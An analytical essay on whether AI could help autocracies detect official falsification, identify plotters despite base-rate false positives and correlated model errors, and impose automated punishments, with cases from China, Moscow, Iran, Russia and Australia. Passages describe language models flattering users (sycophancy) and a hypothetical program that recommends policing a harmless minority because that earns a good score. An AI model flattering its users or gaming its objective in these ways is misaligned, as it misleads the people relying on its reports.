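In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI would make a dictator's errors worse. A machine-learning program adjusts itself to improve its score, and the ruler's ideology influences the program's purpose, how it is scored and how officials interpret the results.

Suppose the ruler believes a certain minority is dangerous, and his police have arrested many of its members. A program that learns from arrest records will then rate the minority as dangerous. The ministry sends more police to the minority's districts, they make more arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the ruler's belief. The people affected have a much harder time protesting successfully in an autocracy than in a democracy, and officials who share the ruler's prejudice may never notice the mistake. If the government also uses AI to delete complaints,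 it loses another sign that a policy is failing.

A more capable AI could correct some distortions in officials' reports if it had the right data. Suppose two towns are equally disloyal, but the minister distrusts the first and sends it 60 of his 100 officers, with the other 40 going to the second. If each officer arrests one person a month, the first town will have 60 arrests and the second 40. A program that only counts arrests will rate the first town 50 per cent more dangerous. An AI that reasoned as well as a competent analyst would divide arrests by officers and find no difference, provided it knew how many officers were in each town.

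The program's goal is harder to correct. If the minister rewards the program for producing arrests, a more capable program will produce more of them. It might even detect that the minority is harmless and still recommend policing it heavily, because that earns a good score.

A commenter on Farrell's later post objected that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 without especially good data on what its subjects think. This is a fair reply to the claim that delusion will bring the regime down, but a weaker one to the claim that delusion leads to bad policy, since the regime also survived the famine.

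### Going round the officials

The clearest evidence that technology can bypass dishonest officials comes from China's automation of its air pollution monitors. Cities automated their monitors on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution each city reported just before and just after the change. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air cannot have become that much dirtier overnight in so many places, so the earlier reports must have understated the pollution.

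The American Economic Association notes that the estimated change in reported pollution was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities, though only 33 of the increases were statistically significant. Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The old figures had therefore been least reliable where the government most needed them.

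This worked without advanced AI because a machine can measure dust. To find out whether farmers trust the government, which no instrument can measure, a ruler needs something that can read complaints, court files and local news, and a more capable AI might help with that. In Pan and Chen's prefecture, the ruler's problem was a shortage of readers he could trust. Most of the complaints stayed online because the prefecture could delete posts only from websites it managed. An AI working for the province could have read them all and listed the ones missing from the prefecture's reports.

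AI could also check officials' figures against one another. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, used machine learning to estimate a plausible growth rate and treated the gap between that estimate and reported growth as a measure of falsification. A government could do the same for every county each month. But if the model were trained mostly on figures that officials had all exaggerated by a similar amount, its estimates would include the same exaggeration.

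Suppose an official inflates a figure, and each independent record has a chance d of exposing him. With n records, the chance that at least one of them exposes him is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If checking one record has a 20 per cent chance of exposing an official's false report, checking ten independent records has an 89 per cent chance. An AI that can compare tax returns, electricity bills, lorry movements and satellite pictures would therefore make crude lies very risky. The calculation fails if the official controls all ten records, because he can make them agree.

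### Who keeps the records?

Chinese local leaders control the staff and budget of the local statistics bureau. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, describes some of the ways this lets them distort data. A leader can tell the bureau to make up numbers. He can also ask firms to overstate their income, or to pay extra tax that he later returns. An AI that compared the firm's accounts with its tax payments would find that they matched, because the firm did pay the tax. To detect the scheme, it would also need a record of the refund.

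Nian studied a reform that gave the job of checking local data to people who had a different employer from the officials they checked. In 2005 the central government placed survey teams in about 40 per cent of counties, and in 2009 it began using them to look for falsified data. Officials they caught could face anything from a warning to dismissal. Counties with a team exaggerated their yearly growth by about 0.6 percentage points less than other counties did. Their leaders also seem to have put more effort into real growth, since more firms opened and banks lent more.

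Reported growth averaged about 10.8 per cent, so 0.6 points is a modest improvement. Nobody has shown that these counties exaggerated as much as the average autocracy in Martínez's study, but if they did, the teams removed about a fifth of the exaggeration. Nian attributes the change to fear of punishment and found no sign that the bureaus had become better at statistics.

In a simplified version of Nian's reasoning, an official inflates his figures when

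aV > pL,

where V is what promotion is worth to him, a is how much the false figure improves his chance of getting it, p is the chance that someone catches him and L is what he then loses. Suppose a false figure raises his chance of promotion by 5 percentage points, and punishment would cost him as much as promotion would gain him. He cheats if the chance of detection is 2 per cent and stops if it is 10. AI can raise p. It does nothing to L if the ruler protects the official who got caught.

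Officials can also keep information out of the records in the first place. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues recount that when a new illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished the doctor who reported the outbreak and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. A more capable AI in Beijing might have picked up worried messages between doctors or a run on hospital beds, but it could not have detected the outbreak from the reporting system alone.

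Officials sometimes change the facts to suit the measurement. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. Satellite pictures and address records would have confirmed the moves, but an AI would also have needed honest answers from the villagers later about whether they had work and enough to eat.

### New intermediaries

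Even if an AI replaced ten thousand reporting officials, people would still have to choose which records it reads, write its instructions and decide who sees the results. The ruler would have far fewer people to distrust, but each could distort much more of the reporting. In October 1989, for example, the head of the Stasi's analysis group held back a report. Software could have written that report in minutes, but he could still have held it back.

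A ruler could have the AI report to him directly, or give copies to rival agencies and compare the copies' answers. This would be easier than running several secret services, because copies cost little. The comparison would reveal whether one agency had changed its copy's instructions, but not an error that all the copies shared because they were given the same false figures.

If the AI reports that a governor has falsified his accounts, the governor will blame the software. If he has powerful friends, the engineer who runs it may lose her job, and her replacement will know to set it to flag fewer governors. Pan and Chen point out that some officials may prefer not to know what their subordinates are doing, so that they can plead innocence when a scandal breaks. Cheap AI would take away the excuse that they lacked the means to find out, so they would have a reason to oppose it or to keep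 the relevant files from it.

Officials who could not keep AI from reviewing their reports would learn to write reports that it accepts. An official with access to a similar model could revise his report until that model rated it honest, perhaps by admitting a few minor failures. Inspectors would then need evidence beyond the report itself, because its wording would no longer indicate whether he was honest.

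Some false records are also useful to superiors. Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, observed staff at a Chinese street-level agency and at the US Census Bureau. Officials in both places often cared more about what the data would do than about its accuracy, and some of the false data helped an overstretched office do its job. Wallace similarly suggests that inflated growth figures may be partly a ritual by which local officials show they understand the political game. A ruler who knows the figures are false and finds the ritual useful may not want an AI to correct them.

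### Would the machine flatter him?

Language models tend to agree with the user and may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, a weakness called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They attributed it partly to how companies train the models. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

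In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, and said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term reactions. That August the company reported that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of the questions designed to provoke such replies, down from 14.5 per cent. The figures are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy.

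A dictator's developers may find it harder to try to train a model to report honestly. They would have to mark some answers as correct even though they displease him, and someone would have to approve those marks. If frightened officials rate the answers, the model will learn to give the answers they like to see.

A ruler can question an AI model without revealing who he is, which he could not do with a minister. This gives him a way to check for flattery that earlier rulers lacked. He can also ask one copy of the model why his land reform is succeeding and another why it is failing, then compare the evidence each gives. These checks only help a ruler who suspects that he is being flattered.

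Training a model to avoid politics causes a different problem. A ruler who asked a typical Chinese chatbot why a protest had spread might get the official explanation, or none.

The ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, since a government that has a model's weights can undo at least some of its political restrictions. But the uncensored model would still be working from the same falsified files. A rival who could question it might also learn how weak the ruler was, as the Bulgarian plotters did from their security service's reports.

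### Warnings that change nothing

A ruler may ignore even an honest adviser. In June 1941, Soviet intelligence warned Stalin repeatedly that Germany was about to invade, and he dismissed the warnings as disinformation.

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model how dictators come to make such mistakes. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Egorov and Sonin argue that a disaster requires both a miscalculation by the leader and institutions that prevent better-informed subordinates from stopping him. They mention Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

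A dictator who avoids clever ministers because they might replace him could get competent advice from an AI instead, as long as he trusted it to obey. He would then no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence in an adviser, though he still would when appointing generals and governors.

But the program would have no more power to stop the ruler than his ministers had. Its advice might persuade him if it had a long record of being right when theirs was wrong. To establish that record, someone at court would have to keep a list of the ruler's mistakes and show it to him.

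## Do false alarms remain when the system is far more accurate?

A secret police force that uses AI to find plotters must choose a decision threshold, the risk score at which officers act. As in face recognition, a lower threshold means more innocent people are flagged (false positives), and a higher one means more plotters are missed (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that "there's no perfect setting."

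They also claim that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. They argue that citizens adapt, that officials distort the data, and that real threats are so rare that false alarms will always outnumber them. On this last, mathematical point, they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

### One plotter in ten thousand

The share of flagged people who are real threats is

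sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)),

where p is the base rate, s is the share of threats the system catches and c is the share of innocent people it clears.

In a city of one million people with 100 plotters, p is 0.0001. If s and c are both 99 per cent, the system flags 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of its flags are right. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's own example, with ten threats in a million people, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent. But it rises a great deal if the system gets better at clearing the innocent. In this table, the system always catches 99 of the 100 plotters.

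| Innocent people cleared (c) | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 91% |

More processing power might raise c, but the formula would still hold. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong until the system's false alarm rate, 1 − c, falls below the base rate. For most flags to be right in this city, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

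A system can have a high overall accuracy and still be useless. Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 999,900 of the million people, making it 99.99 per cent accurate, but it would find none of the 100 plotters. Rules that sound strict can also produce many false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks each person for 1,000 suspicious attributes. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of having each one, and so has five on average. Flagging only people with 15 or more would still produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. By the same calculation, a threshold of 20 would produce fewer than one, but it would miss any plotter with 15 to 19 attributes.

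### Better choices at every threshold

This argument is more than twenty years old. After the September 2001 attacks, the American defence department funded research into finding terrorists in commercial and government records. An editorial in *Scientific American* calculated that a system with a 99 per cent success rate would miss ten of 1,000 terrorists and accuse 2.8 million innocent people. Taipale (2007) complained to the Senate that many critics of data mining misunderstood it.

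The most useful reply, *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003), pointed out that critics assumed the software assesses each person once, separately from everyone else, and gives a yes or no. Real systems can rank people by score and then assess them again.

In the simulation, innocent people's scores average 0 and terrorists' scores average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The two groups overlap so much that no threshold works well. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of innocent people catches only about 20 per cent of terrorists, and one that catches 99 per cent of terrorists flags about 80 per cent of innocent people. If a better system moved the averages 6 standard deviations apart, it could catch 99 per cent of terrorists while flagging about 0.012 per cent of innocent people. The ruler would still have to choose a threshold, so Anastasopoulos is right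 that no setting is perfect, but the ruler would lose much less by choosing badly.

Jensen and colleagues then rescored each person by averaging her score with those of her contacts. This can raise the score of a terrorist who looks harmless but has suspicious contacts, and it usually lowers an innocent person's high score, because her contacts tend to have low ones. The new scores gave better results at every threshold, even though half of each person's links led outside her own group. Under ideal conditions, in which the police knew exactly who belonged to each group of five and averaged all five scores, they could catch about 85 per cent of terrorists, instead of 20, while still flagging only 1 per cent of innocent people.

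The simulation favoured the method, because 2 per cent of its groups were terrorist cells, a base rate 200 times that of the city above. Jensen and colleagues also explain that a second look does not help to find someone who works alone. It can even make matters worse when the software makes the same mistake about a whole group, because each member's high score then seems to confirm the others'. An example is a prayer circle whose members all send money to the same foreign charity.

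However accurate the software is, officials still choose the threshold for flagging someone. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials' incentives make them willing to accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives. Suppose they consider one missed plotter as bad as 1,000 wrongly flagged people. They would then flag anyone with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter. Even if the software estimated these chances perfectly, nearly everyone just above the threshold would be innocent, because the officials chose to set it that low.

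### Can anyone forecast a rebel with 99.99 per cent accuracy?

It depends on whether the police are looking for something that already exists. A system with access to a woman's messages might establish very accurately whether she now belongs to a group planning a strike. It would be harder for the system to predict whether she will join a riot next spring, because that hasn't happened yet.

The police would struggle to find out how accurate their forecasts were. Once they have locked someone up, as in Xinjiang, they cannot learn what she would have done, so a wrongly arrested person looks just like a plotter stopped in time. Someone the system missed may eventually reveal herself by leading a protest. The police can therefore count some false negatives but hardly any false positives, and the share of flags that are right depends mostly on the number of false positives.

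The authorities could run the system silently for a year, recording whom it would have flagged but leaving those people alone. This would give them some real outcomes to check the flags against. But an official who let a real plotter go free would struggle to justify that decision afterwards, and the police would presumably still arrest some of the flagged people for other reasons, which would obscure what those people would otherwise have done.

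Past cases are also scarce. To be 95 per cent confident that a system catches at least 99 per cent of plotters, a government would need to test it on about 300 known plotters without a miss. If the country had only 20 known plotters and the system caught all 20, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86 per cent. Even if a more capable AI could learn from fewer cases, nobody could verify its accuracy without cases to test it on.

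Even an AI that understood everyone perfectly could not know about events that have not happened yet. Suppose 1,000 people in the city would each organise a protest if a relative died in police custody, and each has a 10 per cent chance of this happening in the coming year. About 100 of them will become organisers. The AI could name the 1,000, but nothing yet distinguishes the 100 from the other 900. To catch all 100, it must flag all 1,000, so it can clear at most 99.91 per cent of the innocent. If it flags only half of them, it catches about 50 organisers. In both cases, only about one flag in ten is right. However, a ruler who regards all 1,000 as dangerous would not call the other 900 false alarms.

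### Ten thousand files to review

Someone has to check the alerts before the police act on them, unless the state is willing to punish people automatically. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this check undoes much of the benefit of AI, because alerts pile up waiting for analysts. Democracies depend on human checks too. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the European Union's highest court relies partly on human review to control false positives when software screens air passengers.

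If an officer takes a week to look into one person, the 10,098 flags in the city would occupy about 200 officers for a year. A country of 1.4 billion people with the same rates would need about 280,000 officers, nearly three times the number of domestic security police that Minxin Pei estimates China has.

AI analysts would remove most of this bottleneck. At 10,000 words a day per person and $1 per million tokens, a model could read everything the flagged people in the city wrote and said in a year for about $48,000, provided the police had the recordings.

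Suppose this second check also catches 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of innocent people, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. About 100 of the 9,999 innocent people and 98 of the 99 plotters would still be flagged. About half of the flags would then be right, as if a single check had cleared 99.99 per cent of innocent people. A third independent check would leave one innocent person and 97 plotters. Two or three mediocre systems could therefore in principle do what no single system can, though each extra check would miss about one more plotter.

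### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The second check is much less useful if both checks are wrong about the same people. A novelist might spend months reading about explosives and the president's travel arrangements. If the first model flags her, a second model given the same search history will probably flag her too, however thorough its analysis.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a simple way to represent shared errors. How well a model handles a case is

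Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ,

where U reflects how easy the case is for every model, ξ is random variation that affects only this model, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the models have in common. The model errs when Z falls below a cutoff. If each check alone is wrong about 1 per cent of innocent people, the number still flagged after both checks is about 100 when ρ is 0, but about 1,300 when ρ is 0.5 and 3,800 when it is 0.8. In the last case only about one flag in 40 is right.

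Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So better models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

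Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that models' errors are also correlated when they make forecasts, which are closer to what a security service wants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, which in police work would mean more false alarms. These models are now old, and a correlation between forecast errors is not the same quantity as ρ. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found strongly correlated errors when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities.

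Taking a vote among models does not eliminate errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

Human reviewers may make different mistakes from a good model, even though they are worse readers in many ways. A reviewer who clears 90 per cent of innocent people, independently of the software, would leave about 1,000 of the 9,999 on the list. A second model that clears 99 per cent of innocent people but shares errors with the first at a ρ of 0.5 would leave 1,300. A ruler might therefore have a reason to keep human reviewers even when machines outperform them.

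### What happens when AI reviews real alerts?

Companies that defend computer networks already have a version of this problem. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that their security centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that some studies find close to 99 per cent of them are false. AI review of these alerts is probably the nearest thing to a test of AI review of suspects.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, of which 225 came from real attack steps. The agents could search the network's records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a person. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. All five missed at least 40 per cent of the attacks. When a search returned nothing,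 the agents often took this as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place.

An agent got more decisions wrong when it was asked to review its own work. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. Under the first method, the agent made most of its changes by reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

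Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between agents. One investigates and commits to a conclusion, and another challenges that conclusion without seeing the first one's private reasoning. A judge decides between them and can send the investigator back for missing evidence. The system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attacks and, going by the published rates, wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

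In that test about 95 per cent of the alerts it passed on were attacks, because attacks made up 18 per cent of all the alerts. With the same error rates, it would flag 97 plotters and about 11,700 innocent people if it were used as a first check on the whole city. If it were used as a second check on the 10,098 people already flagged, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first check, it would flag about 96 plotters and 117 innocent people.

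Other results look even better but rest on small samples. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cleared all 50 harmless alerts in one set. A system with a false alarm rate of nearly 6 per cent would do the same about one time in 20, so 50 alerts are too few to show whether GPT-5 could clear 99.99 per cent of harmless alerts.

Network attacks are also easier to detect than political conspiracies. They leave traces in logs, and the researchers knew which alerts were attacks because the attacks had been staged for the recording. Still, fresh evidence should help in political cases too. Rereading the novelist's search history would not clear her, but checking her publishing contract might. Jensen and colleagues' second check also worked by adding information, in their case about a person's contacts. A state with many independent records could make its second check far more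 independent of the first than if two models read the same file, though an innocent person who looked guilty in every record would still be wrongly flagged.

Errors that fall repeatedly on the same people do have one advantage for the police. If the system screened the city every month and made unrelated mistakes each time, it would wrongly flag about 114,000 different people in a year. If it made the same mistakes every month, it would wrongly flag the same 9,999 people, whom the police could investigate once and then add to a list of people to ignore. Jensen and colleagues criticised an American computing society for overlooking this difference when it predicted three million false accusations a year.

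### When the target is discontent

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a ruler who wants to find everyone who dislikes him. Truex imagined a country where one person in a hundred is a real dissident. There, if a system caught 99 per cent of dissidents and cleared 99 per cent of everyone else, about half of the people it flagged would be dissidents, without any second check. If 30 per cent of the city opposed the government, the same system would flag 297,000 opponents and only 7,000 supporters. If the system were right just 75 per cent of the time about both groups, about 56 per cent of the people it flagged would still be opponents.

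A poor system can also produce a good total if the ruler knows its error rates. When a share f of the population is flagged, the true share of opponents is

(f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

The 75 per cent system would flag 400,000 people, or 40 per cent of the city, and the formula gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, which is the correct 30 per cent. The ruler could then know how unpopular he was without being able to trust any single flag. But he would need to know s and c, which are hard to measure when people hide their opinions.

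A list of 300,000 opponents also wouldn't tell the police which 100 of them are organising something. Searching only within that list would help a little, because one in 3,000 people on it is an organiser, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole city. With 99 per cent accuracy, about 3 per cent of the new flags would be right, compared with 1 per cent when searching the whole city. The real share may be lower, since discontented people who are planning nothing probably look more like organisers than contented people do.

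## What happens when punishment follows without human review?

A government whose software produces more alerts than its officers can check could stop checking them. In automated sanctioning, a system imposes a penalty, such as a fine, travel ban or blocked account, without a person reviewing the case. States have used it, at least in part, to enforce quarantines, dress codes, conscription and welfare rules, though people often did more of the work than the word "automated" suggests.

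### What reviewers do besides catching errors

Human review takes time, during which the accused can find a document, call a lawyer or leave the country. The reviewer can let someone off with a warning. She may also take a bribe, and occasionally she refuses to impose a punishment that the rules require.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public help make policy, because they always have some freedom in how they apply it. Serebrennikov, Khodzhaeva and Shepeleva (2023), in *'Street-level Algorithm'*, apply this idea to software. When a program decides cases, that freedom passes to the people who design it. A clerk who sees that a rule is producing absurd results may be able to stop applying it immediately, but a program repeats the mistake until its developers notice and correct it.

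A driver can bribe a policeman to forget an offence, but a policeman can also invent an offence to get a bribe. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2019) models how corruption affects the ruler. Security agents can enrich themselves by using their political influence at the ruler's expense, or through corruption that does not directly harm him. In the model, the ruler is still more likely to stay in power when corruption is impossible, because corruption distorts the agents' incentives to prevent threats. A ruler might therefore want software that fines people directly, even if it were no more accurate than a policeman. However, anyone who can edit the database could still sell exemptions.

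Amodei fears losing the safeguard of human refusal. Without reviewers, nobody can refuse to approve a penalty, though someone may still have to tow the car or make the arrest. The person flagged can't explain herself until the punishment has started. She then has to prove her innocence, and may struggle to find anyone with the power to lift the punishment.

### Moscow's quarantine app

In April 2020 Moscow introduced an app called Social Monitoring for people with Covid-19 who were recovering at home. It soon covered people with symptoms of other respiratory infections too. The app prompted patients to take selfies at unpredictable times and sent each one to the city with the phone's location. A patient who missed a prompt, moved more than 50 metres from her registered address or did not install the app faced a fine of 4,000 roubles, about 56 dollars, each time.

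By the second half of May, about 60,000 people had registered and the city had issued about 54,000 fines, worth 216 million roubles. Serebrennikov and colleagues write that about 30 per cent of users were fined, which would mean an average of three fines per fined user. Human Rights Watch's *Intrusive Tracking App Wrongly Fines Muscovites* (2020) reports instead that 30 per cent of fined users had several fines, so one of the two may have misread the original figure.

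Human Rights Watch estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of people were wrongly fined while obeying the rules. One woman was fined for missing a selfie request while asleep in the ambulance taking her to hospital. Euronews' *Russia's tracking app sparks fury after mistakenly fining users* (2020) reports that Svetlana Bystrova never installed the app, yet two of her four fines were for leaving her flat, which the app had supposedly detected.

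The fines were automatic in practice, because the person who formally approved each one could not decline it and the procedure did not include asking the patient for an explanation. But doctors had at least some say in whom to register, which mattered later.

The head of the city's information technology department said that "no fines were issued by mistake". By the end of May, patients had filed over 2,500 complaints and more than 200 appeals, and three petitions against the app had collected over 94,000 signatures. A lawyer helping more than 100 patients said appeals were failing because people had to prove they had done nothing wrong. But according to later press reports cited by Serebrennikov and colleagues, people who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time. In July the city cancelled most of the fines, and by the second wave of infections it no longer issued them automatically.

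The Moscow Times' *Moscow Lifts Covid Fines to Prop Up Falling Incomes* (2022) reports that Moscow's mayor later promised to repay 13.6 billion roubles in other Covid fines, but excluded people who had broken orders to self-quarantine.

During the second wave, some doctors stopped registering every patient. One patient recalled a doctor telling her family that they didn't have to use the app if they didn't want to. Other patients knew from experience that nobody would fine them for missing a selfie, but the app still influenced their behaviour. They kept sending selfies because they were afraid of a possible penalty or wanted to protect other people.

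Complaints had almost disappeared by the third wave, but the city had fixed the app and relaxed its enforcement at around the same time. Serebrennikov and colleagues say they therefore cannot tell how a strict app that worked properly would have fared. Their findings about users come from 28 interviews, mostly with people under 30, so they have little evidence about older patients, who may have found the app harder to use.

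Better AI might have prevented many of these errors. It could have checked the ambulance records before issuing the woman's fine, or recognised that an app nobody had installed could not have tracked Bystrova. An AI could also review punishments in place of a person, but it could catch errors and still offer none of the delay, discretion or refusal that people provide.

### Text messages to Iranian drivers

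In Iran, people do much of the detecting. According to UN News (2025), the UN's fact-finding mission found that ordinary citizens vetted by the government can use an app called Nazer to report women without a headscarf. In the mission's description, quoted in Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*, the user enters a car's number plate, the time and the place, and the car's registered owner immediately receives a text message. The message warns that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores such warnings. If the owner is a taxi driver, he then has a reason to police his passengers.

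Warning texts go out automatically and cost almost nothing, but confiscating a car takes officers, a tow truck and somewhere to keep it. Amnesty International relayed police figures from June 2023, about two months into an earlier campaign of such messages. The police had sent almost a million warnings, issued 133,174 orders to take a vehicle off the road for a time, and confiscated about 2,000 cars, or roughly one for every 500 warnings.

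Enforcement on the road can also turn violent. National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law* reports that in July 2024 police shot and paralysed a woman who, according to activists, had received one of these messages.

None of this has restored obedience to the headscarf rules. Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* describes women sitting in Tehran's cafés in 2026 with their hair uncovered, while senior leaders warn against provoking protests during the war with the United States. Iran approved a law in 2024 with harsher penalties and more surveillance, but the Supreme National Security Council halted it, according to Gulf News' *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them*.

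The authorities have put more pressure on businesses instead. Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* reports that the authorities closed at least seven Tehran cafés and restaurants on one day in July 2026. Some women say clinics and banks have turned them away, according to Último Segundo's *Com mais mulheres sem véu, regime do Irã mira em boicote* (2026). The government may return to stricter enforcement. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* reports a new "moral security" court in Tehran and a renewed presence of morality police.

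The Iranian case is weak evidence about anger at mistaken penalties, because many of the women who received warnings had broken the rule and objected to the rule itself. A perfectly accurate system would have angered them too, and might have angered more women, because it would have caught more of those who broke the rule.

### Russia's draft register and Henan's red codes

Until 2023, Russian officials generally had to hand a man his draft summons in person, so he could delay it by not answering the door. A law passed that April created an electronic register of summonses. The law treats a summons as delivered seven days after it appears there, even if the man has never seen it, and then bars him from leaving the country. If he does not report within 20 days of the date on the summons, he faces further restrictions, including bans on driving, taking out loans and registering property.

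A military office still decides whom to summon, but the restrictions are designed to follow from entries in the database. A clerical error can therefore keep a man from boarding his flight before anyone has heard his side. It is less clear how the law works in practice than what it says, because there are no reliable public counts of how many men the system has restricted or how many of those restrictions were mistakes. The register needs only databases that other agencies consult, not advanced AI.

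In Henan, officials chose the targets and the health code system imposed the restriction, the reverse of how Moscow's app worked. According to the disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, officials there had red codes assigned to 1,317 bank depositors in June 2022. Five officials were punished. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people elsewhere in China had also received red codes because of ordinary errors, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

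The false health results came from officials, not from a mistake by the software, and every station or hotel that checked the depositors' codes then enforced them. Without the codes, officials would have needed many policemen to stop 1,317 people in different places, and some might have refused or told others. A more capable AI could have noticed that the depositors had neither tested positive nor met anyone who had, but the same officials might have been able to tell it to ignore this.

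### Robodebt

The best-documented case of automated error comes from a democracy. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by mistake. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records, which it often spread evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program averaged her annual income of 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have been earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming to earn nothing. The arithmetic was correct, but the rule made no sense for anyone whose income changed during the year.

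The matching, the letters and many of the debt calculations were automatic. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for instance by contacting employers. Now recipients had to find payslips, sometimes years old, and if they could not, the government usually relied on the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

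The press and the courts exposed the scheme. Newspapers began reporting false debts around the end of 2016, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the use of averaging. These rulings were unpublished, and the government went on averaging without appealing against them. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case, it finally conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

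In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. A more capable AI could presumably have given the same warning, and officials could have ignored that too.

Moscow cancelled most of its fines within about three months, while Australia took three years to abandon averaging. Muscovites with the app had all suffered the same faults during the same few weeks, but an Australian who received a letter about an old debt may have assumed that the mistake was her own. Still, the comparison probably makes autocracies look better at correcting errors than they are. We know about Moscow's errors because they caused a public scandal. An error that affected only prisoners or political suspects might never have become public.

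### Does wrongful punishment weaken a regime?

The usual argument that indiscriminate punishment tends to backfire comes from research on civil wars. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas argues that if an army punishes villages regardless of what their inhabitants have done, staying out of the rebellion does not keep anyone safe. Joining the rebels may even be safer if they can offer protection. He allows that such violence can succeed where the rebels are too weak to protect people.

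The same reasoning applies to fines. Let q be the chance that the state punishes someone who breaks a rule, e the chance that it punishes someone who obeys, and L the loss from a penalty. By obeying, a person reduces her expected loss by

(q − e)L.

If q is 30 per cent, e is 10 per cent and the fine is 1,000 roubles, obeying saves her 200 roubles on average. If better software cuts e to 0.1 per cent, obeying saves her 299 roubles, about 50 per cent more, even though the state catches no more offenders and the fine stays the same. If e were as high as q, the fine would give her no reason to obey.

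In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Afterwards, insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others, and deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks. This is the opposite of what Kalyvas's argument implies. Brutal and inaccurate punishment can therefore reduce resistance, at least for a time and where the state has overwhelming force.

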